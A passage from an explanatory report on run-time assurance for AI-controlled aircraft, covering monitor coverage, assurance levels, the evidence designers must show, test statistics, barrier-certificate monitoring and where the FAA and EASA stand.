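| 30–40 m | Up to 14 m/s | Up to 10 m/s | Up to 10 m/s |
| 0–30 m | Up to 8 m/s | Up to 10 m/s | Up to 8 m/s |

Every flight passes through the lowest band on the way up and down, so the company can plan flights only in winds of up to 8 m/s. If the camera monitor worked in winds of up to 10 m/s, the limit for the whole operation would rise to 10 m/s, but a better parachute would not raise it. The drone also needs a reliable wind forecast, because it can't descend to land without leaving the covered region if the wind strengthens to 12 m/s during a flight.

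The formula is weak because it counts a point as covered if any monitor and any backup work there, even if they deal with different dangers. For example, a monitor that detects a geofence crossing would count towards covering a point where nothing could detect a stall. Nagarajan and colleagues use a stricter condition, that the monitor can trigger a suitable backup. The published standard partly addresses the problem by separately requiring the monitor to detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of a safe state. A careful designer would calculate coverage separately for each hazard.

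### How rigorous the monitor's development must be

Aviation standards grade the rigour of development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level D, for functions whose failure would have minor effects. Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while the 2021 edition of the run-time assurance standard was still a draft, state that the components that bound a function must have the same level that the function itself would need, so a level A function needs a level A monitor.

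The published text instead requires the level that a safety assessment calls for, and recommends basing the assessment on the hazards that a failure of the complex function would cause. The result is often the same. If an AI controller's failure could crash an air taxi and only the monitor can prevent it, the monitor's failure could also lead to a crash. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues conclude in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that the monitor must meet the highest level required of the function.

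But an assessment can also arrive at a lower level by taking account of a pilot or of empty land below. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone that would fly over unpopulated areas, where losing it would endanger few people. A monitor would end the flight if the drone left its permitted area. The required level therefore depends on the assessment's assumptions. Boeing's assessment rated a false MCAS command as major, which corresponds to level C, because it assumed that pilots would correct the command.

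### What designers have to show

No single kind of evidence covers everything a monitor has to do.

| What designers must show | Suitable evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor keeps working when the AI fails | Proof that the two are isolated, analysis of shared parts, fault injection | Shared causes that nobody considered |
| The inputs are trustworthy | Checks against a second sensor, fault injection | Wrong readings that agree |
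| The monitor acts in time | Proof of the longest possible delay, timing tests on the real computer | Rare delays, if there is no proof |
| The backup is safe throughout the covered region | Proof on a model, simulation, flight tests near the edge | Behaviour missing from the model |
| False interventions are rare and mild enough | Shadow mode, flight tests, service record | Rare events, until the fleet has flown for years |

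**Independence.** A malformed command from the AI could corrupt the monitor that reads it. The draft standard sent the command directly to the monitor, but the published version sends it through the input manager first.

Designers can also prove some properties of the monitor's software. Torens and colleagues write monitoring rules in a formal language called RTLola, whose tools turn the rules into program code. Before the monitor runs, the tools determine how much memory it needs and how to order the calculations so that each value is ready when another rule needs it.

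These checks do not establish that the code calculates the right thing. The paper prints a line of generated code below the formula it should implement, which gives the direction error that a 370-metre position error could cause:

arctan(370.4 / (range − 370.4))

The printed code instead calculates 370.4 / range and subtracts the arctangent of 370.4. At a range of two nautical miles, the formula gives 6.3 degrees, but the printed code gives a negative number, which could never exceed an error limit. The code is only an illustration, and the brackets may have been lost when the paper was prepared, but a monitor containing this line could pass the checks on memory and order. The tools print the formula beside the code so that a reviewer can find such errors.

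A monitor needs trustworthy inputs. Torens and colleagues apply theirs to ADS-B, a radio system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. A broadcast can be wrong or forged, so guidance from RTCA, a US aviation standards body, allows automatic avoidance manoeuvres only against aircraft whose position a second sensor has confirmed. That sensor interrogates the other aircraft by radio. Among other conditions, the distances from the two sources must agree to within 0.25 nautical miles (463 metres) and the altitudes to within 200 feet (61 metres).

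The check must run at least every 10 seconds. At the assumed maximum closing speed of 600 knots, two aircraft come about 3.1 kilometres closer in that time. The altitude comparison would also usually miss an error in the other aircraft's altimeter, because both values usually come from that altimeter.

The position limits also depend on the errors being independent. RTCA combines six errors of 69 to 185 metres by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives 367 metres. This is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but if one cause pushed all six in the same direction, they would add up to 846 metres.

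Fault injection means deliberately feeding a system bad data to see how it responds. It works best when engineers vary the fault systematically. The A330's computers read the angle of attack 25 times a second, so two spikes up to 10 seconds apart have 250 possible spacings. With an automated test, engineers could have tried them all in 250 runs for each spike shape, including the 1.2-second spacing that caused the Qantas accident.

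The standard requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to choose and start the backup. For a drone flying at 20 m/s towards a boundary, each extra tenth of a second of delay means the monitor must trigger 2 metres further from the boundary.

The backup must have a command ready when the monitor selects it and must keep the aircraft within the predefined bounds. The standard only recommends that the backup inform the monitor when it can't work. Without this information, the monitor could hand control to a failed backup.

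Some functions need no separate backup. In the collision-avoidance design by Torens and colleagues, when data is doubtful, the monitor withholds warnings or limits manoeuvres to either vertical or horizontal ones. This is safe in their example because a pilot is looking out in clear weather. An aircraft with nobody on board would need another way to avoid collisions.

The standard recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent chatter. A monitor that intervened needlessly on every flight could therefore meet the mandatory requirements, as long as each intervention kept the aircraft within its bounds.

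Designers can reduce false interventions by making the monitor wait for several bad readings in a row. Suppose a monitor reads a sensor 25 times a second and one reading in 1,000 is wrong by chance. If it acts on single readings, it will intervene falsely about 90 times an hour. If it waits for three in a row, the rate falls to about once in 11,000 hours, and the monitor acts only 0.08 seconds later. These figures assume that each error is independent of the last. A single spike on Qantas 72 lasted for many readings, so waiting for three bad readings would not have protected against it.

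### How much testing can show

Suppose each recovery has a probability p of doing harm. The probability of n harmless recoveries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence, which is approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 2,000 harmless recoveries, the risk could still be as high as 0.15 per cent each, or one in 667. The 1,670 test recoveries of Auto GCAS without a failure give a limit of 0.18 per cent.

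The same rule applies to flight hours. Torens and colleagues explain that European requirements for passenger-carrying air taxis require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through flight hours alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. By the end of 2009, all A330s and A340s together had flown about 1 per cent of that total. A single catastrophic failure would raise the number of hours needed to about 4.7 billion, and a significant software change could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

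There also has to be enough testing to support the claim. Auto GCAS made its test recoveries in only 141 flight hours, so even if none of them had been a false intervention, the true rate of false interventions could have been one in 47 hours.

Timing tests have the same limitation. In the pendulum experiment described earlier, none of 10,000 measured commands from the neural network missed its 4-millisecond deadline. If the measurements were independent, up to 0.03 per cent of commands could still be late, which at 250 commands a second would be one every 13 seconds. A mathematical proof of the longest possible running time would be much stronger evidence.

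The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and this assumption is easy to overlook when the tests are simulated. The delivery robot strayed further on its test track than expected from nearly 1.2 million simulated runs, because the track's corners were sharper than those in the simulation.

### Why design evidence has to carry the rest

Engineers can make the target more manageable by dividing it:

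catastrophic failures per hour = (AI errors per hour × probability that the system fails to contain one) + (false interventions per hour × probability that one is catastrophic)

If the AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the run-time assurance system must contain all but one in a million of those errors to meet the target of one catastrophe in a billion hours. This calculation does not yet include false interventions.

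| The AI makes a dangerous error once in | Hours without an error needed to show this | Share of errors the system may fail to contain | Successful recoveries needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Each of these programmes is far smaller than one of three billion flight hours. The table also shows why the standard warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. The more often the AI makes mistakes, the more reliable the monitor and backup have to be. With evidence from only 2,000 recoveries, the AI could be allowed no more than one dangerous error in about 1.5 million hours.

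Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail during an AI error than at other times. Suppose the AI makes an error once in 1,000 hours, and 1 per cent of its errors come from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting them. Those cases alone would cause a catastrophe once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the permitted rate. Testing the AI and the monitor separately would not reveal the problem, so engineers have to trace which sensors, power supplies and software the two share.

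Limits on the monitor's authority help with the second part of the equation. If false interventions occur once in 10,000 hours, no more than one in 100,000 may be catastrophic, even if everything else is perfect. Flight tests can't demonstrate that number, but engineers may be able to prove that a limited command can never take the aircraft outside its operating envelope from any state in normal flight. That proof would cover every false intervention within its assumptions, however rare the cause.

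The argument for a passenger aircraft therefore has to rely mostly on design evidence, which includes proofs about the software, analysis of shared causes of failure, and failure rates for hardware parts that have flown on many other aircraft. Flight tests check the assumptions behind that evidence, such as how quickly the aircraft responds to a command. A small drone over empty land has a less demanding target, so testing can supply a larger share of its evidence.

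### A monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate

One of those assumptions is that conditions in service match those used in the safety proof. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to check this during operation while limiting the rate of false alarms.

A barrier certificate here is a function B of the vehicle's state that rises as danger increases, unlike the barrier functions used for the X-62A, which fall. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, a vehicle that starts with B = 0.04 has at most a 4 per cent chance of ever leaving the safe region. When engineers train B from data, the third condition may fail in the real world, for example because the wind is stronger than in training.

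The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every step:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × change in B)

The monitor chooses λ before each step, based on earlier changes. The method resembles betting that B will rise, and if B does not rise on average, no betting strategy can be expected to win. The probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm limit (α = 0.05) raises the alarm at a score of 20. It can check the score at every step without exceeding this limit, whereas repeating an ordinary statistical test at every step would produce more and more false alarms.

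A stricter false-alarm limit delays the alarm. To keep the score from going negative, λ can be no larger than 1/B. If B rises from 0.04 by 10 per cent a step and the monitor bets the maximum, the score reaches 20 after 32 steps, when B is about 0.84. But the score can grow only 25-fold before B reaches 1, so with a false-alarm limit of one in a billion, the monitor would give no warning of this rise.

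Cao and colleagues simulated the system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting points, with valid certificates and a 5 per cent limit. With their adaptive betting method and a constant threshold, false alarms occurred in at most 0.9 per cent of runs from any starting point.

They also tested the monitor on a robot arm under neural-network control, with faults such as rotated commands or a force pushing the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. This fell to 19 when the monitor's alarms stopped the arm. In some runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. With the monitor stopping it, the arm completed its task in about 6 per cent of faulty runs, slightly fewer than without the monitor.

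The team used a lower threshold early in each run to get faster alarms on the arm. This weakens the guarantee, because the formula then allows false alarms in up to about 27 per cent of runs instead of the nominal 10 per cent. A constant threshold keeps the limit at 10 per cent, but with it the arm left its workspace in 40 runs instead of 19.

Cao and colleagues have not tested the method on aircraft, for which three other points matter. First, the limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, so a 5 per cent limit still allows an average of 50 false alarms in 1,000 flights. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 flights at 5 per cent, the limit for each flight would have to be one in 20,000. Second, an alarm means only that the certificate no longer fits the data. In one simulation with added disturbances, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm although none left the safe region.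 Those alarms were statistically correct, but an operator would probably think stopping those runs was needless. Third, a vehicle can head for danger without raising an alarm if its behaviour remains consistent with the certificate.

### Where the regulators stand

Regulators have to accept the evidence before an aircraft can fly, because a standard alone does not give permission. One way they do so is by recognising a standard as a means of meeting their rules. On 18 November 2026, for example, the FAA accepted a different ASTM standard for 65 sections of its rules for smaller aeroplanes. According to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*, following the standard is voluntary, and manufacturers may propose other methods.

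Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept that machine learning needs new forms of evidence. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency set out its approach in July 2024 in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that the FAA's roadmap gives no dates for the adoption of AI, whereas EASA's expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA also planned at the time to issue a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early and discuss how to certify it.

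EASA has published more detailed proposals. On 10 November 2025, it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026, comments on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal. EASA's draft technical guidance, published in June, now covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

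A conference paper by EASA (2026) describes the evidence regulators should ask for, including the limits of the intended operation, tests in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and a plan for detecting worse performance in service. The paper also warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, so a designer who relies on a pilot as the backup would have to show that the pilot can realistically do the job.

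EASA suggests that AI tools that aviation organisations use may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies the output. Run-time assurance follows similar reasoning, but a monitor in flight has seconds to check a command. It often can't establish that the command is right, only that the aircraft could still recover from it.

The industry is also writing a standard for developing the machine-learning components themselves. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and the engineering organisation SAE International are preparing it jointly as ED-324/ARP6983. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025. At the time, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. An analysis of what the standard lacks for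 reinforcement learning, the method used to train the AI pilots on the X-62A, is due in June 2027.

In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to align how they approve advanced technologies and automated flight decks (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Common rules would matter to manufacturers because a monitor's required level of assurance depends on the safety assessment. If the two agencies gave different credit to a pilot or a backup controller in that assessment, the same monitor could be acceptable in one market but not the other.
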